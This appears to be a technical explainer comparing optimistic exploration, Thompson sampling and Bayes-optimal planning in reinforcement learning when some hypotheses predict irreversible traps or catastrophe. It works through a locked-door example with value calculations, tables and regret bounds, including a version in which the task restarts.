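# Thompson sampling and Bayes-optimal exploration when some hypotheses predict catastrophe

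## The setting and the three decision rules

When an agent does not know how its environment responds to its actions, every action yields both reward and information. Exploring means choosing an action at least partly for the information. An agent that never explores may stick with a mediocre option forever, but exploring too much sacrifices reward. Most of the theory assumes that a failed experiment causes only a temporary loss. If some of the agent's hypotheses predict a catastrophe, meaning a very large loss, a single trial may lose more than the agent could gain from anything it learns.

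Three rules for choosing actions recur in the literature. An optimistic agent acts as if the most favourable hypothesis it still considers plausible were true. Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, draws one hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if that one were true. The Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected return across all the hypotheses, taking into account what the agent will learn along the way. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) puts the three in separate families. The relevant difference here is how they treat an improbable hypothesis that predicts catastrophe.

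### States, policies and value

The standard model of the agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For example, a houseplant that has lost its label could be dry, healthy, waterlogged or dead. Each day its owner waters it or leaves it alone, and the reward is a day in flower.

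A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "water when the soil is dry". The policy of an agent that learns may depend on everything that has happened so far as well as on the present state. The value of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward that it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_t \;\middle|\; S_0 = s\right]$$

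The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.95$, a flower two weeks away counts for about half as much as a flower today. A flower every day forever is worth 20 at this discount factor and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so permanent harm, such as killing a plant that would have flowered daily, is a finite loss.

The simplest case has one state and several actions. This is a multi-armed bandit, named after casino slot machines. The gambler learns which machine pays best, but no pull changes the machines available later.

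### Hypotheses and beliefs

A hypothesis is a complete model of how the environment responds to actions. The agent assigns a probability $b(h)$ to each hypothesis $h$. These probabilities are called the prior before the agent has observed anything and the posterior afterwards. The agent computes the posterior with Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observations under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they sum to one.

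Suppose the plant's owner thinks it is 70 per cent likely to be a thirsty species and 30 per cent likely to be a succulent that rots when wet. The owner waters it, and the next morning the leaves have gone soft. If that happens to 10 per cent of thirsty plants and half of succulents, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.07 and 0.15, so the posterior probability of a succulent is 0.15/0.22, or about 68 per cent. An owner who had never heard of succulents would have given that hypothesis a prior of zero, and no number of soft leaves could have raised it. A prior that gives the truth no probability, or far too little, is misspecified.

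### Traps and regret

A trap is a state or set of states, such as the dead plant, that the agent cannot leave and from which it can never recover the lost reward. Some traps are also catastrophes, but when a plant that hardly ever flowered dies, the agent is in a trap and has lost little reward. A catastrophe can also be recoverable, as when a frost destroys three years of flowers but spares the roots.

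Regret is the reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knew the true environment from the start. For the plant's owner, it might be the number of flowers missed compared with a neighbour who recognised the species at once. Bayesian regret is the average of that loss over the prior. Regret is a harsh standard when there are traps, because an agent that has fallen into one keeps losing reward relative to the informed agent at every later step, however much it has learned. Asymptotic optimality is a gentler standard, which requires that in the long run the agent do as well as is still possible from its current situation. An owner whose plant has died meets this standard whatever they do, because no action can produce more flowers.

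Much of the field developed around recoverable environments, in which an agent that switches to the optimal policy late still regains almost all the value. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes a popular test problem of this kind, the Chain, which has five states in a row. One action usually moves the agent along the row towards a reward of 10, but there is a constant chance of slipping back to the first state with a reward of 2. Slipping back is the worst that can happen, and the agent can set off again at once.

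### Optimism

Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on, if $h$ is true. An optimistic agent keeps a set $C_t$ of hypotheses that are still plausible at time $t$ and chooses

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a}\;\max_{h \in C_t} Q_h(s_t,a)$$

The optimistic rule maximises over both actions and hypotheses. In bandits, its usual version is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, trace UCB to a 1985 policy of Lai and Robbins that Auer and colleagues simplified in 2002. For each action, UCB adds a bonus to the average reward so far. The bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{\log t / N_t(a)}$, where $N_t(a)$ counts the earlier trials of that action. Rarely tried actions get a large bonus, which encourages the agent to try them.

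The inner maximum keeps only the most favourable hypothesis, so how bad the action would be under the others does not affect the choice. The usual defence, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues repeat, is that the agent cannot lose much either way, because it collects the reward if the favourable hypothesis is right and gets evidence for building a better model if it is wrong. This defence assumes that the agent can still use the evidence.

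### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling replaces the inner maximum by a random draw. The agent draws a hypothesis $h_t$ from its posterior, computes the optimal policy for $h_t$, and follows that policy until the next draw:

$$h_t \sim b_t, \qquad a_t \in \arg\max_{a} Q_{h_t}(s_t,a)$$

At each draw, the chance that the agent starts a given course of action equals the probability it currently assigns to that course being best, ignoring ties.

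Thompson sampling began in medicine. Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, defended using data, "however meagre, as a guide to action", when someone must act before more can be collected. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, describe the problem he had in mind, in which a doctor wants to find the better of two drugs while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. If the results so far give the first drug a probability $P$ of being better, Thompson suggested giving it to a share $P$ of the next patients and the other drug to the rest. A good drug with a run of unlucky results then stays in use, and fewer patients receive the worse drug as the evidence comes in.

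The idea was little known for most of the century. Strens (2000) applied it to MDPs in *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*. There the agent solves the drawn hypothesis by dynamic programming, which computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The designer chooses whether the agent redraws at every step, after a fixed number of steps, or at the end of each episode, a stretch of activity after which the task starts again. The last version is now called posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), and Osband and colleagues proved a bound on its Bayesian regret in 2013.

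Thompson's rule for the two drugs uses the probability that a drug is better, but not how much better it is. It also doesn't use the severity of any harm. If the posterior probability that the plant is thirsty is 32 per cent, an owner who follows Thompson sampling waters the dry soil on 32 draws in a hundred, whether too much water makes a succulent lose one flower or kills it.

### Bayes-optimal planning

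The Bayes-optimal agent makes no draw. It treats its own beliefs as part of the state and plans over pairs $(s,b)$ of physical state and belief. The enlarged decision problem is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, and its solution satisfies a Bellman equation, one that defines the value of a situation through the values of the situations that may come next:

$$V(s,b) = \max_{a}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s',b')\right]$$

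$V(s,b)$ is the best expected return that an agent in state $s$ with beliefs $b$ can obtain. $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, which most of the literature takes as known; if the agent is unsure of rewards too, $R$ is replaced by its average over the agent's beliefs. $P(s' \mid s,a,b) = \sum_h b(h)P_h(s' \mid s,a)$ is the agent's overall probability of arriving in $s'$, an average of the hypotheses' predictions weighted by their probabilities. $b'$ is the posterior given by Bayes' rule after the agent arrives in $s'$ and, if rewards are uncertain, sees the reward it collects there.

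Because $V(s',b')$ in the last term depends on the later belief, an action that will sharpen the agent's beliefs gains exactly the expected value of the better decisions that follow. The rule therefore needs no separately tuned exploration bonus. A spoonful of water may do little for the plant today and still be the best choice if the leaves will show by tomorrow which species it is. Possible harm is also weighted by its probability, so a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 takes 10 off the value of an action.

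Replacing $b'$ with $b$ in the equation gives a greedy Bayesian agent, which plans as though its beliefs would never change. It also weighs harm by probability and size, but it sees no point in the spoonful of water and is in general not Bayes-optimal.

For MDPs with finitely many states the beliefs often take the form of counts. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give the standard version, in which the agent keeps a number $\phi_{s,a,s'}$ for every transition and uses

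$$P(s' \mid s,a,\phi) = \frac{\phi_{s,a,s'}}{\sum_{s''}\phi_{s,a,s''}}$$

An owner starts with a prior equivalent to having seen one revival and one collapse. After watering the dry plant eight times and seeing six revivals, the owner puts the chance of revival at 7/10. One more revival would raise it to 8/11. The planner can compute that change in advance, along with every other change that could follow, but the number of possible futures grows so fast that only small problems can be solved exactly.

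This approach predates the term "reinforcement learning". Vlassis and his co-authors cite operations researchers of the 1950s and 1960s, including Bellman, who studied how to control Markov chains with uncertain probabilities. J. J. Martin published a book on the problem in 1967, and in his 2002 doctoral thesis Michael Duff gave the Bayes-adaptive MDP the form that later authors use.

"Optimal" here means optimal by the agent's own beliefs. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) describes the resulting behaviour as the best course for a Bayesian agent with respect to its prior, and notes that its expected performance cannot exceed that of an agent that knows the true MDP. The optimal policy may also never discover the truth. Qu and colleagues cite a theorem that Rothschild proved in 1974 about discounted bandits, which shows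 that the optimal policy eventually settles on one arm and that, with positive probability, it is the wrong one. The agent stops testing once another test would be expected to lose more reward than it would gain later, after discounting. If an untested option might be ruinous, it may be sensible never to find out whether it is.

Ortega and Braun object that this makes the optimal policy a very risky bet, because the agent must fix its plan for every contingency before it has any evidence that the prior is adequate. They regard Thompson sampling as more than an easily computed substitute, since an agent that does not know which policy is best can assign each candidate a probability and choose one to follow by sampling from those probabilities. Their objection about priors is fair, but it favors Thompson sampling less than it seems to, because Thompson sampling starts from the same prior.

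### The link between optimism and posterior sampling

Optimism and Thompson sampling look unlike each other, one deterministic and one random. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, showed that in bandit problems the same analysis covers both. Write $f(a)$ for the true average reward of action $a$, $A^*$ for the best action, and $U(a)$ for an upper confidence bound, the highest value of $f(a)$ that is plausible on the data so far. A UCB algorithm picks the action $\bar{A}$ with the largest $U$, so $U(\bar{A})$ is at least $U(A^*)$, and therefore

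$$f(A^*) - f(\bar{A}) \;\le\; \big[f(A^*) - U(A^*)\big] + \big[U(\bar{A}) - f(\bar{A})\big]$$

The left side is the regret of one choice. The first bracket is almost never positive, because $U$ is almost always a true upper bound. The second is how much the agent overestimates the value of the action it took, and it shrinks as the agent repeats that action. Optimism works because the agent incurs regret only when it takes an action whose value is still uncertain, and taking that action reduces the uncertainty.

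Because Thompson sampling draws from the posterior, the action $A$ that it samples and the unknown best action $A^*$ have the same probability distribution given the data so far. The function $U$ depends only on the data, so $U(A)$ and $U(A^*)$ have the same average. Adding one and subtracting the other therefore leaves the expected regret unchanged and splits it into the same two brackets, with $A$ in place of $\bar{A}$ and an equals sign in place of the inequality. Regret bounds proved for optimistic algorithms thus carry over to Thompson sampling on average over the prior. A UCB algorithm is only as good as the bounds its designer chose, whereas the equation for Thompson sampling holds for every choice of $U$, including the best one.

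With $K$ actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and $T$ rounds, Russo and Van Roy obtain

$$\text{Bayesian regret} \;\le\; 2\min\{K,T\} + 4\sqrt{KT(2+6\log T)}$$

For two actions, this guarantee allows an average loss of about 0.43 per round over ten thousand rounds and about 0.05 over a million. The guarantee is loose, but the average loss per round still goes to zero as the number of rounds grows.

There is reason to suspect that Thompson sampling is optimism with randomness added, which would be a strength in a bandit. The conditions on its regret bound matter more once catastrophe is possible. Rewards must lie in a known range, and the bound grows in proportion to that range, so an outcome a million times worse than an ordinary loss makes the guarantee a million times weaker. The proof also compares each choice with the best action available at that moment. If an action permanently destroyed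 the better options, the benchmark would fall too, and the lasting damage would not count as regret. The bound is also an average over the prior, so it is only as reliable as the prior. Russo and Van Roy show that acting on a wrong prior multiplies the bound by at most the largest ratio of true to assumed probability, but that ratio has no limit when the assumed prior leaves out the truth.

Another reassuring result for bandits has a similar gap. According to Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, Guha and Munagala proved in 2014 that for two-armed bandits, Thompson sampling picks the worse arm at most twice as often, on average over the prior, as the best possible policy would. The theorem limits how often mistakes happen, regardless of how bad each one is. For applications in which one bad result would be intolerable, Russo and Van Roy suggest letting the sampler choose only among actions already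 judged conservative, so the caution comes from whoever selects those actions.

In an environment with traps, an optimistic agent would try the ruinous action at once. Does drawing hypotheses at random keep a Thompson sampling agent from trying it, or only delay the attempt until a later draw? And where a Bayes-optimal agent avoids the action altogether, how much of its safety comes from planning, and how much from a prior that already located the danger correctly?

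## A worked example: one unknown door and one safe option

A problem with just one irreversible choice can show the effect of Thompson sampling's random draw. The example below does not come from any paper, and its arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand.

An agent is in a room where it receives a reward of 0.5 for each step it stays. It can leave at any step through a door that locks behind it. The door leads either to a better room, where the reward is 1 per step forever, or to a trap, where the reward is 0 per step forever. The agent knows these rewards but doesn't know where the door leads. It assigns probability $q$ to the trap and $1-q$ to the better room. Suppose $q$ is accurate, so that a fraction $q$ of all such doors lead to traps.

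It helps to multiply the discounted total by $1-\gamma$:

$$V = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_t\right]$$

A steady reward of 0.5 then has a value of 0.5, and every value lies between 0 and 1. The discount factor is 0.99 unless stated otherwise, so one point of reward on the first step adds 0.01 to the value. To begin with, let $q = 0.9$.

### Opening now, opening later and staying out

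The optimistic agent opens the door at once because a 10 per cent chance of the better room is plausible by any ordinary standard, and under that hypothesis opening is worth 1 and staying 0.5. Averaged over both hypotheses, opening is worth $1-q = 0.10$.

A Thompson sampling agent that redraws at every step draws the better room with probability 0.1 and opens the door, or draws the trap with probability 0.9 and stays. The reward for staying is 0.5 under both hypotheses, so staying provides no evidence about which is true, and Bayes' rule leaves $q$ at 0.9. The agent therefore has the same 10 per cent chance of opening the door at each step until it does so. The probability that it has opened the door after $n$ draws is $1-q^n$, which is 65 per cent after 10 draws and 99 per cent after 44.

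The agent learns the truth when it walks through the door, as it would in a bandit. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) describes a Thompson sampling agent with two equally likely hypotheses. If it draws the favourable one, it tries the action that reveals the true system and makes the best choice from then on. But behind the locked door, the agent has no choices left, so it cannot use what it has learned.

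The value of Thompson sampling follows from what can happen on one step. With probability $1-q$ the agent opens the door, which is worth $1-q$. With probability $q$ it collects 0.5 and faces the same problem again one step later:

$$V = (1-q)^2 + q\big[0.5(1-\gamma) + \gamma V\big]$$

Solving for $V$ gives

$$V = \frac{(1-q)^2 + 0.5\,q(1-\gamma)}{1-q\gamma}$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ this is $0.0145/0.109$, or about 0.13. The agent does slightly better than the optimist because it earns 0.5 per step until it opens the door, which happens on the tenth step on average. Those early steps carry about 8 per cent of the total discounted weight. The advantage shrinks as later rewards count for more. At $\gamma = 0.999$ the value is 0.104, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 it falls to the optimist's 0.10.

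Over an unlimited lifetime, the Thompson sampling agent and the optimist end in the trap with the same probability, $q$. The Thompson sampling agent is certain to eventually sample the hypothesis that the door leads to the better room, and its sample doesn't affect what is behind the door. In this example, random sampling affects only when the agent makes the optimist's mistake.

How soon the agent opens the door depends on how often it redraws. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016), the agent follows each drawn hypothesis for an "effective horizon", which is long enough to contain all but a small fraction of the discounted future. If that fraction is 5 per cent, the horizon here is 299 steps, and the value of Thompson sampling rises to about 0.46, close to the 0.50 from never opening the door. Almost all of the gain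 comes from discounting. The agent still ends in the trap nine times in ten, but it now takes thousands of steps on average to reach the door, by which time the loss hardly counts.

Distance can also delay the agent. Suppose the door is at the end of a short corridor, so the agent must draw the better room three times in a row to get through, and any draw of the trap sends it back to the start. It then needs 1,110 draws on average instead of 10. This would be a poor safety feature, because the same delay keeps the agent out of rooms that are worth entering. Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, study a chain of states whose last state pays $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. If an agent redraws at every state, the average number of attempts it needs to reach the end grows exponentially with the length of the chain,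 whereas an agent that keeps its draw for a whole attempt needs two on average.

The Bayes-optimal agent compares 0.10 with 0.50 and stays. Waiting brings no information, so the comparison is the same at every later step and the agent never opens the door. In one case out of ten, the door leads to the better room and the agent never finds out, which is the incomplete learning that Rothschild described. An agent that knew the truth from the start would earn 0.55 on average, so the Bayesian regret on this scale is 0.05 for the Bayes-optimal agent, 0.42 for Thompson sampling and 0.45 for the optimist.

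Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many mistakes as the best possible policy when every arm remains available and changes only when the agent plays it. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) extended this result from two arms to any number, and showed that it also holds when later mistakes count for less. The result doesn't cover the door, because walking through it removes the option of staying. If each step spent in the worse of the two rooms counts as a mistake, discounted as before, staying out gives a mistake rate of 0.10 and Thompson sampling gives 0.83, more than eight times as high.

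### The size of the loss

So far the trap has only been a place without reward. Let it pay $-L$ per step instead, so that it is a catastrophe as well as a trap when $L$ is large. Values can now fall below 0. Opening the door is worth $(1-q) - qL$, and it beats staying only if

$$q < \frac{0.5}{1+L}$$

When $L = 0$, the Bayes-optimal agent opens the door if the probability of the trap is below 1/2. When $L = 1{,}000$, it opens the door only if that probability is below about 1 in 2,000.

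The Thompson sampling agent opens the door with probability $1-q$ on each draw, whatever $L$ is, because its choice depends only on which action is best under the hypothesis it draws. When it draws the better room, it opens the door, and the trap's payoff is irrelevant because that hypothesis rules out a trap. When it draws the trap, it stays, whether the trap pays 0 or $-1{,}000$.

With $q = 0.01$ and $L = 1{,}000$, the agent has a 99 per cent chance of opening the door on its first draw. Opening it has an expected value of $0.99 - 10 = -9.01$, compared with 0.50 for staying. An experimenter could easily miss the problem, because in a test with fifty such doors there is a 61 per cent chance that none leads to a trap. In that case, an agent that opens every door earns twice as much as one that opens none.

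The Thompson sampling agent ignores the size of the loss only when the uncertainty is between hypotheses. Suppose it instead had a single hypothesis, that a random mechanism behind the door sends 1 per cent of visitors to the trap. It would maximise expected reward under that hypothesis, so it would compute $-9.01$ for walking through and stay out on every draw. The chance of disaster on walking through is the same in both versions, but the agent's behaviour depends on whether the designer described that chance as ignorance about a fixed fact or as randomness within a known environment. A Bayes-optimal agent would stay out in either case.

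Ortega and Braun point out that Thompson sampling is a form of probability matching, the psychologists' term for choosing in proportion to probability. People tend to do this when predicting which of several events will come next, naming each about as often as it occurs instead of always naming the most likely one. If one of two events occurs 90 per cent of the time, matching is right 82 per cent of the time, while always naming the more likely event is right 90 per cent of the time. Matching is easier to justify for Thompson sampling in a bandit, because its probabilities shift towards the better action as evidence comes in. But the closed door supplies no evidence, so the agent keeps matching fixed odds.

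The amount of time left doesn't affect Thompson sampling's choice either, for the same reason. *Policy Gradient Optimization of Thompson Sampling Policies* (2020) gives the extreme case of a single remaining period, when it is best to choose the action with the highest expected reward and Thompson sampling explores too much. In the original version of the door, with $q = 0.9$ and one step to go, nothing the agent learns can help it later. It still opens the door on one draw in ten, for an expected reward of 0.1 instead of the safe option's 0.5.

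A designer can make the size of the loss matter again by restricting which actions the agent may choose. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) suggests allowing only actions whose expected reward, averaged over the agent's beliefs, is above a chosen level. A level of 0.5 would keep the door shut in both examples. The tutorial adds that an excluded action can become available later if experiments with similar actions raise its expected reward. Here there is no similar action, so the restriction would be permanent.

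### When the good outcome is very unlikely

Thompson sampling is much safer than optimism when the reward that tempts the agent is itself improbable. Suppose the better room has a probability of one in a million and the agent makes 1,000 draws. The probability that it opens the door is

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{1000} \approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1 per cent. It would need almost 700,000 draws to reach an even chance of opening. An optimist who still counts the better room as plausible opens the door on the first step and is almost certain to end in the trap. An optimist could of course set a stricter standard of plausibility, but then everything depends on where the designer draws the line. Thompson sampling needs no such line.

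If the trap's reward is 0, the Thompson sampling agent's value is 0.49995, so it loses almost nothing by occasionally opening the door. Its safety still depends on how rarely it opens the door, and a large enough loss can outweigh that rarity. The value falls to about 0.40 if the trap's reward is $-1{,}000$ per step and to about $-99$ if it is $-1{,}000{,}000$, even though the agent opens the door equally rarely in all three cases.

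Thompson sampling rarely opens the unknown door when the benefit is unlikely, because opening it is the better choice under few of the hypotheses it samples. If instead the catastrophe is unlikely, it opens the door nearly always, which is the more worrying case for anyone concerned about rare disasters. An optimistic algorithm opens the door in both cases.

### Paying for an inspection

Now give the agent a third choice. It can spend one step inspecting the door, which pays nothing on that step and reveals with certainty what is on the other side. The agent can then open the door if it leads to the better room and stay if it leads to the trap. Inspecting first is worth

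$$\gamma\big[(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot 0.5\big]$$

With $q = 0.9$ this is $0.99 \times 0.55$, or about 0.54. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore inspects, giving up half a point of reward once for a one-in-ten chance of doubling its reward on every later step. $L$ does not appear in the formula because an agent that has seen the trap never enters it.

Thompson sampling never inspects. An agent that draws the better room opens the door immediately, because inspecting would waste a step, and one that draws the trap stays, because inspecting would lose half a point. Each hypothesis fully specifies what is behind the door, so an agent that plans as if one were true has nothing to learn by inspecting. The optimist doesn't inspect either, because it also plans under a single hypothesis.

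The values below show what the inspection changes at different levels of risk. They are all for $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Probability of the trap | Trap pays per step | Open at once | Thompson sampling | Never open | Inspect first |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 1% | −1,000 | −9.01 | −9.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

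In the second row, a one-step check separates one of the best available outcomes from a very bad one, but Thompson sampling skips the check.

Russo, Van Roy and colleagues make the general point with a bandit that has no trap. One of $k$ actions gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and each is equally likely to be the good one. An additional action gives a reward of $1/(2\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the number of the good action. This reward is at most 1/2, so the additional action is never the best and Thompson sampling never selects it. Yet its reward immediately identifies the good action. With $k = 100$, Thompson sampling tries the candidates one at a time and takes 50.5 steps on average to find the good action, whereas an agent that starts with the additional action takes two.

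The gap can grow much larger in MDPs. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2022) constructs problems with a fixed number of actions where posterior sampling has exponentially larger regret than an algorithm that explores deliberately.

Robots also face the choice of whether to inspect before acting. In *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization*, Lee, Hou and colleagues (2020) consider a self-driving car that must pass pedestrians without knowing where each of them is heading. If the car knew their destinations, an ordinary motion planner could find a safe route. One could compute such a plan for every possible set of destinations and combine the plans according to their probabilities. Lee and colleagues call the separate planners "clairvoyant experts", and note that combining them doesn't produce actions that reduce uncertainty, because each expert plans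 as if the situation were already known. Their method keeps the experts' recommendations and trains a second policy to correct them. In their tests, which included tasks that require costly sensing, this did better than the experts alone. Averaging plans that each assume certainty therefore neglects information-gathering, just as acting on a single randomly drawn hypothesis does.

Rewarding an agent for gathering information is not enough to fix the problem. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, propose a rule that selects actions so as to minimise

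$$\frac{(\text{expected regret in this period})^2}{\text{expected information about which action is best}}$$

This rule would select the revealing action in the tutorial's bandit when there are many candidates. Applied directly to the first row of the table, however, it ranks opening the door above inspecting. Both actions reveal the truth, but in the current period opening earns 0.45 less than an informed agent would, and inspecting earns 0.55 less. Staying earns only 0.05 less but reveals nothing. If the agent opens with probability $p$ and otherwise stays, the ratio is proportional to $(0.05+0.4p)^2/p$, which is smallest at $p = 1/8$, so the agent would open the door slightly more often than under Thompson sampling. Russo and Van Roy designed the rule for bandits, in which a bad choice lowers reward for only one period, and its one-period regret leaves out everything that happens after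 the door locks.

Looking one step ahead works here if the agent also counts all later rewards. Qu and colleagues describe a standard way to improve a policy, which is to choose the action that would be best now if the old policy took over on the next step. In their bandit experiments, one round of this improvement closed much of the gap between Thompson sampling and the benchmark they derived by dynamic programming. They measured success by squared regret, but the same step also works with expected reward. With $q = 0.9$ and a trap that pays 0, opening now is worth 0.10, staying for one step and then switching to Thompson sampling is worth 0.14, and inspecting and then switching is worth 0.54, so the improved agent inspects. If no inspection is available, it stays at every step, as the Bayes-optimal agent does. The method requires the value of Thompson sampling from every situation that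 might come next. For the door, a single formula gives this value, but in a large environment computing it would take a lot of simulation.

### Risks that the Bayes-optimal agent accepts

A Bayes-optimal agent will risk a trap if the expected return is high enough. If it cannot inspect the door, and the trap has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and a reward of $-1{,}000$ per step, the expected reward per step is 0.90 for opening and 0.50 for staying. The agent therefore opens the door, even after accounting for the trap. Among 10,000 such agents, each with its own door, on average one would lose 1,000 per step forever, although opening was the correct choice by the standard of expected return.

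With an inspection available, the agent checks that door first. It stops checking when the risk is smaller still. Inspecting delays the better room by one step, which costs 0.01, whereas opening without looking costs roughly $qL$ in expected losses. The exact condition for opening unchecked is

$$q < \frac{0.01}{L+0.505}$$

For $L = 1{,}000$ this is about 1 in 100,000, which is why opening at once has the highest value in the last row of the table. When the trap's reward is 0, the agent skips the inspection if the probability of the trap is below about 2 per cent. It also skips the inspection if the probability is above about 99 per cent, but then it stays in the first room.

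The agent accepts larger risks when it can use what it learns. In the chain that Tarbouriech and colleagues describe, the Bayes-optimal agent walks to the end on its first attempt, although the reward there is as likely to be $-1$ as $+1$. The agent would lose 1 only once, because it would stay away on later attempts, but it could collect a gain of 1 every time.

How much risk the agent takes at the door depends on the numbers its designer supplies. Raising $L$ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 lowers the highest risk the agent will accept without an inspection from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 2 million, but no finite $L$ lowers it to zero. A designer who wants the door to stay shut whenever the trap has any positive probability has to impose that as a separate rule.

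## Posterior sampling when the task restarts

The standard guarantee for Thompson sampling in MDPs applies to tasks that restart, as many learning tasks do. A chess program gets a fresh board after every game, and a simulator puts a fallen robot back on its feet. If the locked door were part of such a task, an agent that walked into the trap would start the next attempt back in the first room.

### One draw per episode

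Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analysed the method now known as PSRL. The environment has $S$ states and $A$ actions, every reward lies between 0 and 1, and every episode lasts $\tau$ steps. In each episode the agent does the following:

1. It computes its posterior over MDPs from everything it observed in earlier episodes.
2. It draws one MDP from that posterior.
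3. It works out the policy that would earn the most over $\tau$ steps if the drawn MDP were the true one.
4. It follows that policy until the episode ends and records what happens. The environment then restarts from a state drawn from a fixed distribution.

Strens called this procedure Bayesian dynamic programming. Osband and colleagues renamed it because it is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy. Its main practical advantage is that the agent solves only one ordinary MDP per episode, whereas many optimistic algorithms must optimise over a family of plausible MDPs.

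### Why the regret stays low

Let $V(M,\mu)$ be the total reward that policy $\mu$ earns on average in one episode if the environment is $M$. Write $M^*$ for the true MDP and $\mu^*$ for its optimal policy, and $M_k$ and $\mu_k$ for the MDP drawn in episode $k$ and the policy that is optimal for it. The regret of the episode is

$$V(M^*,\mu^*) - V(M^*,\mu_k)$$

The first term is awkward because the agent does not know $\mu^*$. The proof removes it with the same observation that Russo and Van Roy used for bandits. Given the data so far, the drawn MDP and the true MDP have the same probability distribution. $V(M^*,\mu^*)$ is the best value attainable in the true MDP and $V(M_k,\mu_k)$ is the best attainable in the drawn one, so the two are equal on average. Replacing one by the other gives

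$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret in episode } k] = \mathbb{E}\big[V(M_k,\mu_k) - V(M^*,\mu_k)\big]$$

Both terms on the right now concern the policy the agent follows. The first is the reward the drawn model predicts for that policy, and the second is the policy's actual average reward. Expected regret is therefore the average amount by which the drawn model overestimates the policy's reward, and following the policy produces the data that corrects the overestimate.

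The door example gives a quick check. Suppose there is a 90 per cent probability of a trap that pays 0. In the first episode, there is a probability of $0.1 \times 0.9$ that the agent draws the better room when the truth is the trap, and the same probability that it draws the trap when the truth is the better room. Each mistake reduces the reward by $0.5\tau$, so the expected regret is $0.09\tau$. An agent that draws the trap stays put and earns what its model predicted, so it overestimates nothing. An agent that draws the better room and finds the trap expected $\tau$ and gets 0. The average overestimate is therefore also $0.09\tau$, although it leaves out the agents that missed a good room.

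The rest of the proof limits the overestimates. Osband and colleagues split each one into errors about single steps, at the states the agent actually visits. A one-step error costs at most $\tau$ times the error in the drawn transition probabilities, because an episode never has more than $\tau$ reward left to lose. After $N$ trials of an action in a state, the error in those probabilities is of order $\sqrt{S/N}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. Adding up over all steps gives

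$$\text{Bayesian regret} = O\!\left(\tau S\sqrt{AT\log(SAT)}\right)$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps across all episodes. As with the bandit bound, the average loss per step goes to zero as $T$ grows.

The theorem holds for any prior from which the true MDP is actually drawn, including priors with hypotheses in which a wrong move ruins the rest of the episode. The guarantee is weaker for a particular family of MDPs. If the family has prior probability $p$, an argument in the paper's appendix implies that average regret within it is at most $1/p$ times the overall bound. Average regret in an environment that the agent gave a probability of 1 in 10,000 could therefore be up to 10,000 times the bound.

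### The door with restarts

Suppose the door leads to the same place in every episode, and each restart returns the agent to the first room. If the door leads to a trap with reward 0, PSRL opens it the first time it samples the hypothesis that the door leads to the better room. The agent then receives no reward for the rest of the episode, a loss of $0.5\tau$. After that, the posterior rules out the better room, so the agent never opens the door again.

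The optimistic agent suffers exactly the same loss, one or more episodes earlier. For both agents, only the restart limits the loss, by ending the agent's stay in the trap after $\tau$ steps. The loss grows in proportion to episode length, and it has no limit in a single endless episode.

Restarts also change which action is best. An agent that never opens the door loses $0.5\tau$ in every episode when the better room is there, or $0.05\tau$ per episode on average. An agent that opens the door at the first step loses $0.45\tau$ on average, but only once. Opening the door was a serious mistake without restarts, but it is better than staying out when more than nine episodes are still to come.

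The agent can find out with less regret on average by staying in the first room until the last step of the first episode and opening the door then. If the trap is there, the agent spends one step in it. The table compares average total regret over 100 episodes of 100 steps, without discounting.

| Rule | 90% chance of a trap that pays 0 | 1% chance of a trap that pays −1,000 per step |
|---|---:|---:|
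| Never open | 500 | 4,950 |
| PSRL | 90 | 1,001 |
| Optimism | 45 | 1,000.5 |
| Open at the last step of the first episode | 5.4 | 59 |

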